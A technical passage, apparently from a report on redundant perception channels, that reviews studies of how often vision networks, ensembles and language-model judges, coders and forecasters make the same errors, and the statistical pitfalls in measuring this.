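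This conclusion is fair, but the supervised group contained many architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet. If two networks from different groups make errors as similar as those of two networks within a group, changing the objective makes errors differ no more than changing the architecture does. It may still make them differ more than changing the seed would. The test pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, and networks that do badly on them for the same reason will look very similar, regardless of how similar their errors are on ordinary photographs.

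Another experiment by Geirhos and colleagues shows that networks can fail together without giving the same wrong answer. As the researchers added more noise to the pictures, each network increasingly gave a single answer for everything. The supervised ResNet-50 answered "knife", while three self-supervised networks they examined answered "clock". Comparing the ResNet-50 with one of the others would therefore reveal a disagreement, but comparing two of the self-supervised networks would not.

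SimCLR handled some kinds of noise and low contrast much better than the other networks in this study. A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared it with supervised networks trained on images altered in the same ways. These did just as well, so SimCLR's advantage came from the alterations rather than the contrastive objective. An engineer who wants a second channel to cope with noise may therefore gain as much from changing the image alterations used in training as from replacing the objective.

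### What changing the photographs does

The 2021 paper also suggests why such different networks make similar mistakes. A dataset contains shortcuts, regularities that are enough to classify the training images correctly but are unreliable elsewhere. Texture is one example. Networks trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcuts, and a more flexible architecture will not prevent this.

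If this is right, two networks with the same architecture trained on very different data should share fewer errors than two networks with different architectures trained on the same data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet that replaces each photograph's original texture with the style of a painting. They also predicted that a network too constrained to use the usual shortcuts would make different errors, and tested this with BagNet-9, which classifies an image from small patches without considering how they fit together. The table gives κ between each network and an ordinary ResNet-50.

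| Test pictures | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | BagNet-9 | ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Stylised pictures | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Edge drawings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The new training data greatly lowered κ on four of the five sets but barely changed it on silhouettes. Compared with VGG-16, the average fell from 0.66 to 0.31. Geirhos and colleagues report the same pattern for other networks.

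Part of the drop probably comes from unequal accuracy, which by itself limits κ. A network trained on stylised pictures should be much better than an ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising them. The table is therefore weaker evidence that each network could make up for the other's errors than that the two behave differently.

Data do not always matter more than architecture. BagNet-9's average κ is 0.28, slightly lower than that of the network with new data, so a drastic enough change of architecture can evidently make errors less correlated too, although a network that ignores how parts fit together is likely to be a poor channel. Which matters more depends on the size of each change. The comparison here is between a small change of data, from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k, and a large change of architecture, from a ResNet to a BagNet.

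Stylized-ImageNet shows the same objects as ImageNet in the same poses, so it removes a shortcut but doesn't fill gaps in the data, such as a lack of wheelchair users. Separately collected photographs might fill such gaps.

The main part of the 2021 study, which tested 52 networks and 90 people, included networks trained on separately collected data. On sketches, nearly all the networks made similar errors, whatever their architecture or objective. The clearest exceptions, including CLIP (400 million captioned images) and SWSL (940 million images), were trained on very large datasets. Some of these networks made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks. The SWSL networks are especially informative because they are ordinary ResNets and ResNeXts trained without CLIP's objective.

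Training on more data doesn't by itself make a network's errors more like people's. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was the most accurate network on the distorted pictures, but its errors were less like people's than those of many smaller-scale networks. In a statistical analysis of all 52 networks, a large dataset predicted greater similarity to people's errors. The training objective had no significant effect of its own, but the effect of the dataset depended on it. These results are only indirect evidence about redundant channels because they compare networks with people, and two networks that each differ from people may also differ from each other.

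Geirhos and colleagues also investigated what explains CLIP's unusual results. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which made little difference. A CLIP network with a ResNet-50 architecture did surprisingly badly on most distorted images. They conclude that neither the architecture nor the objective alone explains CLIP's results and that the two interact. If so, the effects of separate design changes do not simply add up, and ranking the changes individually is not enough to predict the effect of combining them.

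### How the findings fit together

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues appear to disagree, the first finding that training methods separate errors and the second that they do not, because the two groups mostly changed different things. When the photographs stay the same, both find that contrastive training has about as much effect as a new architecture. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report a κ of 0.65 for SimCLR, compared with 0.76 for a second seed and an average of 0.67 for architectures. The much lower values, from 0.54 down to 0.37, all belong to networks that had also learned from other photographs.

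The conflict comes largely from the term "training method". In the 2021 ranking, the term covers both the dataset and the objective, and the dataset seems to cause more of the effect. The objective may still matter indirectly, because learning from captions lets a network use hundreds of millions of web pictures that nobody has labelled by hand.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of small model on the same CIFAR-10 pictures. Two similar convolutional networks had strongly correlated errors, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of other kinds of model, such as logistic regression. These results are inconclusive, though they seem to contradict the idea that shared data produce shared errors. Each model had only 2,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, and Li and colleagues chose not to optimise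 accuracy. Models this weak may fail because of their own limitations before those of the data matter. The study also used a correlation measure whose values are not comparable with ρ or κ.

### Recent studies of objective and data

A limited search found no 2025 or 2026 study that measures shared errors in current vision or vision-language models while separating the effect of the training objective from that of the data. Several recent papers separate the two effects, or try to, but measure internal representations instead of errors. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for a picture before choosing an answer. Two networks have similar representations if they treat the same pictures as alike.

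In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision networks on 23 datasets. The training objective mattered more than architecture or size for whether two networks' similarity on one dataset carried over to another. But as in the study by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, objective was confounded with training data, because only caption-trained networks had learned from the largest datasets and none of them had learned from ImageNet. Caption-trained networks also had the most similar representations of any group, regardless of architecture or data, which is a reason to check two such networks against each other before using them as separate channels.

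*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) controls for these factors and examines which features of a representation recur in many networks. One comparison uses networks trained on the same 15 million images with a purely visual objective, a caption objective, or both. Another uses seven CLIP networks with the same architecture and objective but different training data. Neither the objective nor the data substantially affected how widely the features were shared.

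In medical imaging, by contrast, the training objective had a clear effect. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared networks trained with different objectives from the same pretrained starting point, using three seeds for each. On chest X-rays, two networks trained on labels often disagreed about which images were most alike, even when they differed only in seed or size. Networks trained by contrastive and other label-free methods agreed much more. A simple linear conversion, fitted on at least 8,192 unlabelled X-rays, still let one network use a classifier built for another with no average loss of diagnostic performance. Networks can therefore arrange images quite differently and support equally good diagnoses, but this does not show whether they would fail on the same patients.

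None of these results can be converted into an error correlation. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared six networks with their ResNet-50 and found that similarity of representations predicted similarity of errors poorly. Ciernik and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship on ImageNet between the similarity of two networks' representations and the difference in their accuracies.

Researchers could directly test the effects of training data and objective with existing networks. To measure how much the data matter when the objective and architecture stay fixed, they could run the seven CLIP networks on the same corrected ImageNet images and count their joint failures. They could test the effect of the objective in the same way with the networks trained on the same 15 million pictures, provided that they compare networks of similar accuracy and use the same kind of final layer throughout.

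## Networks trained on purpose to make different mistakes

Training the second network on separately collected photographs is a more reliable way to make its mistakes differ from the first network's than the other changes, but collecting and labeling those photographs is expensive. A cheaper approach is to keep the same data and change the training goal, so that the second network is trained both to predict the labels correctly and to differ from the first.

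### A penalty for agreeing

Training reduces a network's loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. In classification, the usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label. This loss is about 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 2.3 when p = 0.1. To make two networks differ, designers add a term that raises the loss when the networks are alike. The term can compare their output probabilities, their errors or their internal representations. The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when researchers penalised networks for correlated errors in a method called negative correlation learning.

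One such loss, for networks that train together, is

loss = average own loss − β × diversity

Here the diversity is the networks' average individual loss minus the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. Their averaged prediction is 0.7, with a loss of 0.36, so the diversity is 0.04. If both had assigned 0.7, the diversity would be zero.

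The setting β determines how much the diversity term counts. At β = 0, each network trains independently. At β = 1, the networks' average individual loss cancels out and training minimizes only the loss of their averaged prediction, which is called joint training. The diversity term rewards a spread of predictions on any image, including images that both networks already classify correctly.

### Internal representations forced apart

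Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, applied the pressure inside the network. They trained one ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in the normal way and then a second one with a penalty. During the second training run, a small converter tried to reconstruct the second network's representation at one chosen layer from weighted sums of the first network's. The second network's loss was

loss = label loss + λ × quality of the reconstruction

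The second network therefore did best when it classified the images correctly using features that the converter could not derive from the first network. The converter kept learning too, so reshuffling the same features would not have helped.

The representations diverged easily, and almost completely in the middle layers, but the errors diverged much less. Depending on the layer, κ fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, while the second network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to between 94.3% and 94.6%. If the first network was as accurate as the ordinary ones, the joint failure rate fell from 2.9% to between 2.5% and 2.7%. Of every 100 images the first network got wrong, the second got 50 to 52 right instead of 45.

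This gain is modest, but the training needs no new data and lowers accuracy only slightly. By comparison, replacing a second seed with ALIGN covered 30 more of every 100 failures on ImageNet. When both of Wald and colleagues' networks failed, they gave the same wrong answer nearly three times in four, so comparing their outputs would miss most shared failures. The training's effect on κ also shrank somewhat with more networks. In sets of five, it lowered the average κ between pairs from 0.52 to between 0.47 and 0.49.

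### Fewer joint failures or just more failures

If the first network stays the same, the joint failure rate falls only if the second corrects some of the errors they share. But κ also falls if the second makes new errors on images that the first gets right. The table shows both cases for 1,000 images.

| | Ordinary pair | B corrects shared errors | B adds errors of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images A misses | 50 | 50 | 50 |
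| Images B misses | 50 | 50 | 110 |
| Images both miss | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Images exactly one misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| κ | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

In the middle column, B gets ten of the images right that both networks used to get wrong, but it now fails on ten others that A gets right. In the last column, B still has all 30 failures it shared with A, plus 60 new ones on images that A gets right. This column has the lowest κ in the table, even though the number of joint failures hasn't fallen. If the system stops the car whenever A and B disagree, it will also stop much more often.

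Wald and colleagues got a result close to the last column when they used another measure of similarity at an early layer. The second network's accuracy fell to an average of 84.9% and κ fell to 0.20. The share of images that both networks got wrong works out at about 2.7%, no better than under the milder penalties, while the share that only the second network got wrong rose from 2.4% to about 12%. These figures are rough because accuracy varied a lot between runs. In the extreme case, a network that picks one of ten classes at random is statistically independent of any other network, so their expected κ is 0. It is also nearly useless, because on average it correctly classifies only one in ten of the images the other network gets wrong.

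### Pressure on answers that were already right

If two networks both recognise a pedestrian, their answers can differ only if at least one becomes wrong. Their probabilities can differ while both answers stay right, but at least one network must then be less confident than it could be. Differing is harmless, and possibly useful, only on images that at least one network would otherwise get wrong. A good network gets few images wrong, so most of the pressure to differ falls on answers that were already right.

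In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles with four diversity terms on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Each ensemble had four networks of the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks. It worsened 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks, such as ResNet-18 and DenseNet, and did not significantly change another 29%.

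One of the four terms is the diversity term above. With three ResNet-18s on ImageNet, ensemble accuracy fell from 71.49% at β = 0 to 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9. When diversity was penalised instead, 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks did as well as before or better.

To find the source of the damage, Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the diversity term had driven predictions furthest apart. An ordinary ensemble would have classified most of these images correctly. The same was true for small networks, but they make more uncertain and wrong predictions that can improve, which probably explains why the diversity term helped them.

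If the pressure applied only to errors, it would have little to act on, because training can identify errors only on labelled training images, and large networks end up classifying nearly all of those correctly. The errors that matter occur on new images, and a method that could pick those out in advance would already be an error detector. Yunis (2026), in the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained language models with negative correlation learning and with a variant that gave wrong predictions more weight. Neither differed significantly from ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar text. Forcing representations apart didn't help there either, although it had improved the features that image networks learned.

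These results are weaker evidence against diverse backup channels than against diverse ensembles. Abe and colleagues scored averaged predictions, and one network's new mistake on an easy image can make the average wrong. The same mistake doesn't cause a joint failure if the other network is still right, so the joint failure rate could fall even as ensemble accuracy falls. Abe and colleagues don't report joint failure rates that would show whether this happened.

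Their other main finding carries over better. They also combined existing networks into over 1,000 ensembles and found that mixing architectures helped slightly, but using more accurate networks helped far more, even though accurate networks made very similar predictions. Higher accuracy can likewise reduce joint failures even when the networks' errors are more similar. Two channels that each fail on 5% of inputs with a κ of 0.4 fail together on about 2.2%, while two that each fail on 2% cannot fail together on more than 2%, even if they are exact copies.

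### Members that only appear to differ

Joint training, which directly optimises the performance of the whole ensemble, gave lower accuracy than independent training for all eight architectures that Jeffares, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested on ImageNet in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. An ensemble of five ResNet-18s reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. Across the eight architectures, joint training lowered accuracy by about 4 to 14 percentage points.

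Jeffares and colleagues explain this with what they call learner collusion. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is 20 and two networks both predict 19. If one prediction rises by 10 and the other falls by 10, to 29 and 9, their average is still 19. The joint loss has not changed, but the networks' diversity (the mean squared distance from the average) has risen from 0 to 100. The two networks have learned nothing different about the question. They still share the error of 1, but the larger, opposite shifts in their predictions obscure it.

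Three kinds of evidence from numerical prediction tasks support this explanation. As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's error. Each network also had a constant offset, the average amount by which it predicted higher or lower than the ensemble. Subtracting these offsets typically removed about half of the diversity at β = 1 without changing the ensemble's predictions. Finally, randomly removing some networks after joint training steeply increased the error of the remaining ones, but made little difference at most lower values of β.

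The last result makes full joint training a bad choice for redundant channels, because such training can produce networks that are right only in combination. Setting β above 1 to get more diversity is worse. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the loss then has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the networks' predictions differ more, however bad those predictions become.

Researchers still disagree about why joint training fails. Jeffares and colleagues think the false diversity fits the training data but does not carry over to new data. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (2026) reports that, even on the training data, directly minimising the joint loss leads to a higher joint loss than a compromise between joint and independent training. This would mean that joint training fails to find a good solution in the first place. *Logit Averaging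 During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) describes a similar scheme that works well for decoding speech from brain recordings, and suggests that the joint loss itself may not be at fault. But that scheme averages predictions over several trials rather than several networks, so it doesn't show that joint training works for separate channels.

### Diversity on unfamiliar images

Even without a special loss, ensembles do better than their members on unfamiliar images, and researchers had often attributed this to the diversity of the members' predictions. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined that explanation using 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10, 78 trained on ImageNet, and ensembles of four networks. The unfamiliar images included newly collected versions of the test sets, images of the same classes from other sources, and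 images with artificial corruption such as blur and fog.

For single networks, accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed almost the same trend, so their diversity gave no extra protection on unfamiliar images beyond what their accuracy on ordinary images predicts. Ensembles of mixed architectures showed no extra robustness either. An ensemble does better than its members on unfamiliar images, but about as well as a single larger network with the same accuracy on ordinary images would.

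The 2022 paper also tested whether disagreement specifically indicates unfamiliar input. Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But among images that individual networks classified with the same level of confidence, they disagreed about as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. An alarm based on disagreement between such networks may therefore add little to the networks' own confidence scores. Diversity among ordinary networks is not, by itself, evidence of protection against unfamiliar conditions. These ensembles all came from ordinary training, so networks trained to differ might behave otherwise.

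### Ten decoders that specialise

Few recent papers on training networks to differ seem to report how often the networks fail together. *Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (Krieg, Bezner and ten Brink, 2026) does, though for error correction rather than perception. A decoder recovers a transmitted block of bits from a noisy signal. Krieg and colleagues trained ten small decoders together, and for each noisy block adjusted only the decoder that was already closest to the right answer, so each could specialise in the kinds of noise it handled best.

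Before training, the ten decoders were nearly identical copies of a standard decoder. After training, the average overlap between two decoders' failures fell from 0.885 to 0.315. Overlap here is the number of blocks both decoders failed on, divided by the number at least one failed on. For two equally good decoders, this is a drop from 94% of failures in common to 48%. However, every decoder also became worse on its own. If their individual failure rates had doubled, two decoders would still have failed together about as often as before, so the lower overlap alone doesn't show an improvement. The improvement shows in the failure rate of all ten combined, which fell from 0.81% to 0.28%. Training every decoder on every block made the combined result worse.

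This result is hard to transfer to a car's cameras for two reasons. Krieg and colleagues generated new noise for every training step, so the decoders always had new errors to learn from, whereas a perception network is trained on the same labelled photographs repeatedly. A valid block also has to satisfy parity checks, which let the system discard many wrong answers and choose the most likely of the rest, so one right decoder out of ten is often enough. A pedestrian detector's output has no such check, so a car with one right channel and nine wrong ones would still need a way to identify the right one.

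## Surveys of language models from different developers

Most of the comparisons so far involve vision networks that a few researchers trained or picked for the purpose. Language models allow broader comparisons because dozens of organisations have built them separately. Public leaderboards record how each model answered the same thousands of questions, so researchers can count shared mistakes without training anything. But two models from different companies usually differ at once in data, training method, size and details of architecture, and the companies disclose little about any of these. Researchers can therefore rarely tell from a survey why two models fail on the same questions.

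### Picking the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly had picked the same wrong option. The exam questions came from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face, which covers 349 models, and Stanford's Helm, which covers 71. On Helm, where every question has three wrong options, the average across pairs of models was 0.60, compared with 0.33 if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average was 0.42, compared with 0.13 at random.

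These figures cover only questions that both models answered incorrectly, so they are not joint failure rates. They measure the proportion of shared failures that comparing the models' outputs would not detect, which is 60% on Helm.

Random choice is also a low baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose every model that misses a Helm question has a 75% chance of choosing the most tempting wrong option and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the other two. Two models that choose independently then agree with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² ≈ 0.59, almost exactly the measured average. As in Eckhardt and Lee's argument, here applied to wrong answers, the agreement can come from the questions without any special likeness between the two models. Errors in the answer keys have a similar effect.

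The differences between pairs are more informative, because every pair answered the same questions. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 0.07 higher when two models shared a developer and 0.08 higher when they shared a base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 0.02. These effects are small compared with the average agreement of 0.42 and 0.60, so most of the agreement also occurs between models from different companies.

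Models from different companies may not be distinct, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Palmyra's accuracy was 78%, so it shared nearly all of its errors with the Google model. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

### Shared errors among more capable models

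Kim and colleagues also report that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. They estimate that two Helm models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on about 74% of their shared errors, compared with about 52% for two models that are each one standard deviation below average. On the Hugging Face questions, the difference is smaller, 45% compared with 39%.

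On the Hugging Face questions, the tendency of stronger models to agree more disappears when agreement is measured over all questions that at least one of the two models missed. Two weak models then agree as much as two strong ones, and a gap in accuracy within a pair lowers agreement. On Helm, stronger pairs still agree more by this measure. The trend therefore depends partly on the measure and the set of questions.

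Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for the same trend with their own variant of error consistency, κ_p. It corrects agreement for chance in the same way as κ, but it compares answers rather than just right and wrong, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and every question has m options, then

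expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

On a task with two options, if each model puts all its probability on one answer, κ_p is the same as κ.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average κ_p with the models in its group that came from other developers. Grouping the models this way largely avoids the distortion from unequal accuracy. Average κ_p rose strongly with accuracy on two broad sets of questions and within their separate subject areas.

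Part of the rise in κ_p may reflect confidence. If two identical models give probability 0.7 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones on every question, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so κ_p is 0. If they instead put all their probability on one answer, and that answer is right 70% of the time, κ_p is 1. κ_p can therefore rise just because models become more confident in their answers, and better models may well be more confident. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other similarity scores, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

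### AI judges

The clearest recent figures come from language models used to judge which of two answers is better. With only two options, two wrong judges always agree, and the error correlation ρ has the same meaning as for vision networks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested six leading commercial ("frontier") models and five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The frontier models were three Gemini models from Google, plus GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 from three other companies.

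On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, frontier judges from different companies had an average ρ of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini judges. But ρ between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was only 0.07.

A small open-weight judge corrects only a few more of a frontier judge's errors than a frontier judge from another company does, even though its own errors are nearly independent of the first judge's. The frontier judges were wrong on about 11% of the pairs and the open-weight judges on 34%. With those averages, an open-weight judge gets right about 57 of every 100 pairs that a frontier judge gets wrong, while a frontier judge from another company gets about 52 right. The open-weight judge makes so many errors that they often fall on the same pairs as the frontier judge's. An open-weight judge and a frontier judge would also disagree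 on about 35% of all pairs, compared with 11% for two frontier judges, and their outputs would not show which was right.

More capable judges shared more of their errors but failed together far less often. GPT, Claude and Grok had the highest error correlation, 0.56, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because each was wrong on only about 8% of the pairs, they failed together on about 5%. Two open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.20 but failed together on about 16%.

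Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). By this formula, the GPT, Claude and Grok trio is equivalent to 1.4 independent judges and a mixed group of eleven is equivalent to 3.8. But the trio's majority vote was right on 93.3% of the pairs and the mixed group's on 91.5%. The formula is a poor guide to choosing judges because it describes how precisely a group's average error rate can be estimated and does not account for the judges' accuracy.

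The estimates for frontier judges are imprecise because they rest on 400 answer pairs and few errors. The 95% interval for the trio's ρ runs from 0.42 to 0.68. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) reports similar correlations on a different task, about 0.40 to 0.65 among five models from five developers that were given 500 everyday calculations. Answers had to match the reference calculator's displayed digits, and about 35% of the errors were mainly due to rounding, so the strict scoring may account for some of the shared failures.

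### Programs and the opposite trend

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Like Knight and Leveson, they kept only programs that passed a few basic tests. They then checked whether these programs failed the same further tests.

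On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. Majority votes gave 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% to 27% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the model helped most, changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions made almost no difference.

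For each pair, Nogueira and colleagues report how many standard deviations the number of shared failures is above the number expected under independence. With T tests, this score equals ρ√(T − 1), so it grows with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs, with ten tests per problem, and 3.39 on edge cases such as the largest permitted input, with about 21 tests per problem. These scores correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, so most of the increase in the score on edge cases comes from having more tests. Both values exclude programs that never failed and shouldn't be compared directly with a ρ for whole models.

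Like ρ, the score has a ceiling when one program is much better than the other. In the lowest-scoring pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, the shares of fully correct programs were 80% and 45%. This may explain some of the contrast with Goel and colleagues, who compared models of similar accuracy.

But inspection of the programs also showed that weaker models can share simple mistakes that better models avoid, in which case progress makes errors less alike. In one problem, 254 solutions ran out of time because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. In another problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of one underlying mistake, which was to use overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions when the arrangement of the grid's values mattered. As in the 1986 experiment, programs with the same fault did not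 always fail on the same inputs.

### Forecasts scored against the same outcome

The highest correlations in this literature, 0.74 to 0.82, come from forecasting, but they mean much less than they seem to. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

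The trouble lies in the definition of an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For any question, the same outcome is subtracted from both forecasts. Suppose two forecasters produce random numbers around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half of the questions resolve as yes. The forecasts have nothing to do with each other. But the outcome has a variance of 0.25, each forecast has a variance of only 0.04, and the outcome is part of both errors, so the correlation is

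0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

Two random number generators would therefore look more alike than any two of Spiro's models.

Real forecasts follow the outcome to some extent, which makes the inflation smaller. We can estimate its size for calibrated models, where events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. If two such models share only their tendency to follow the outcome, their error correlation is about the variance of their errors divided by the variance of the outcomes. Spiro's accuracy and bias figures imply an error variance of about 0.16, and the outcome variance can't exceed 0.25, so the correlation would be around 0.65 or higher. The models were somewhat overconfident, which lowers this estimate, but a large part of the measured average of 0.77 could still come from the subtraction alone.

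Spiro also checked whether the models might have seen the outcomes during training. Excluding the 27% of questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence left the average correlation at 0.78, but the remaining errors still contain the shared outcome. A better test for redundancy would count the questions on which both forecasts fall on the wrong side of 50%. The expected correlation between two forecasters guessing at random would then be zero.

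In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They defined a model's error as its rating minus a human's rating of the same résumé. The average correlation between models' errors was about 0.65. This measure has a similar problem, because any quirk in the human's rating enters every model's error and can raise the correlation.

### Shared training or shared questions

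Where better models share more errors, one explanation is their training data. Developers all use large parts of the public web, so their models can learn the same false claims and have the same gaps. This alone would make models alike at every level of ability. Explaining a rising trend also requires that weaker models make many mistakes of their own, which hide the shared ones until training removes the individual mistakes.

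Faulty or very hard questions would produce the same pattern, because they account for a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. Chen's 67-model study was an extreme case before its correction.

Wrong labels could make the judges' measured errors on RewardBench correlate even if their true errors were independent. The last column shows the correlations that wrong labels alone would produce if 4% of the labels were wrong, given the judges' measured error rates of 11% and 34%. The 4% is illustrative and slightly above the average that Northcutt and colleagues found in other test sets.

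| Pair of judges | Measured ρ | ρ from 4% wrong labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier judges | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| One frontier, one open-weight | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Two open-weight judges | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The same wrong labels raise the error correlation a lot between two accurate judges, but very little when one judge makes many errors of its own. They could therefore account for more than half of the correlation between frontier judges and all of the correlation between frontier and open-weight judges, but little of the correlation between open-weight judges.

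Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by flipping up to 10% of the labels, which barely changed the average correlation. But they ran this test on the open-weight judges, for which the calculation also predicts hardly any effect. They also adjusted the frontier judges' correlation for how difficult each pair was for the open-weight judges, and it stayed almost the same. This adjustment doesn't rule out difficult or mislabelled pairs as the cause either, because the two groups' errors were nearly unrelated, so the open-weight results can't be used to identify the pairs that are hard for frontier judges.

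Wrong labels are a less plausible explanation for the results on the other test set, PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT, Claude and Grok were right on only 71% of those pairs, and their errors had a correlation (ρ) of 0.60. If their errors were otherwise independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong, or reflect a standard that none of the three models follows, to produce that correlation. The Gemini and open-weight judges were both about 65% accurate, with similar correlations (0.32 and 0.29, respectively).

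The best evidence that the models themselves matter comes from comparing pairs on the same questions, as with the effects of developer and architecture that Kim and colleagues found. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this for all 703 pairs of 38 models, using differences in how the models write. They collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' responses together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between texts x and y is

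(C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

Two texts that each compress to 100 bytes have a distance of 0.3 if they compress to 130 bytes together, because they have many patterns in common, and 0.9 if they compress to 190 bytes together. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the texts to estimate how much of the distance reflects only which characters the models use, and removed that part.

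Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers across ten tests. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on every test. The average score for shared failure, where 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. Similarity of meaning by itself made hardly any difference to shared failure.

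Hard questions and wrong answer keys affect all pairs, so they can't easily explain this. Something in how the developers made the models probably affects which errors the models share. The effect is weak, though. A rank correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking of pairs, which is far too little to justify choosing two channels without testing them together.

These results don't show that training data is the cause. Goel and colleagues found that the trend with accuracy was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. When Hossain and colleagues further trained three small models on which answers people prefer, the error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That training lasted only 100 steps, so it isn't representative of what frontier developers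 do.

### From language to vision

Unequal accuracy and wrong labels have the same effects on any kind of network. The problem with the forecasts can also occur in vision when networks output numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead. If engineers score two cameras' estimates against the same imprecise reference measurement, the errors in that measurement become part of both cameras' measured errors and raise their correlation.

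The near-identical models from Google and Writer are also relevant because vision developers often build on published pretrained networks too. Two suppliers could unknowingly deliver channels with the same origin, but comparing the channels' errors on a common test set would probably reveal this.

The sizes of the correlations measured in language models don't apply to pedestrian detectors in cars. An exam question offers a few plausible wrong answers, whereas a detector that misses a pedestrian isn't choosing among answers of that kind. Language models also learn mostly from text that every developer can collect, while a carmaker may train on footage from its own vehicles. Networks from two carmakers could therefore share less training data than two language models do, but they would still encounter the same fog and parked vans.

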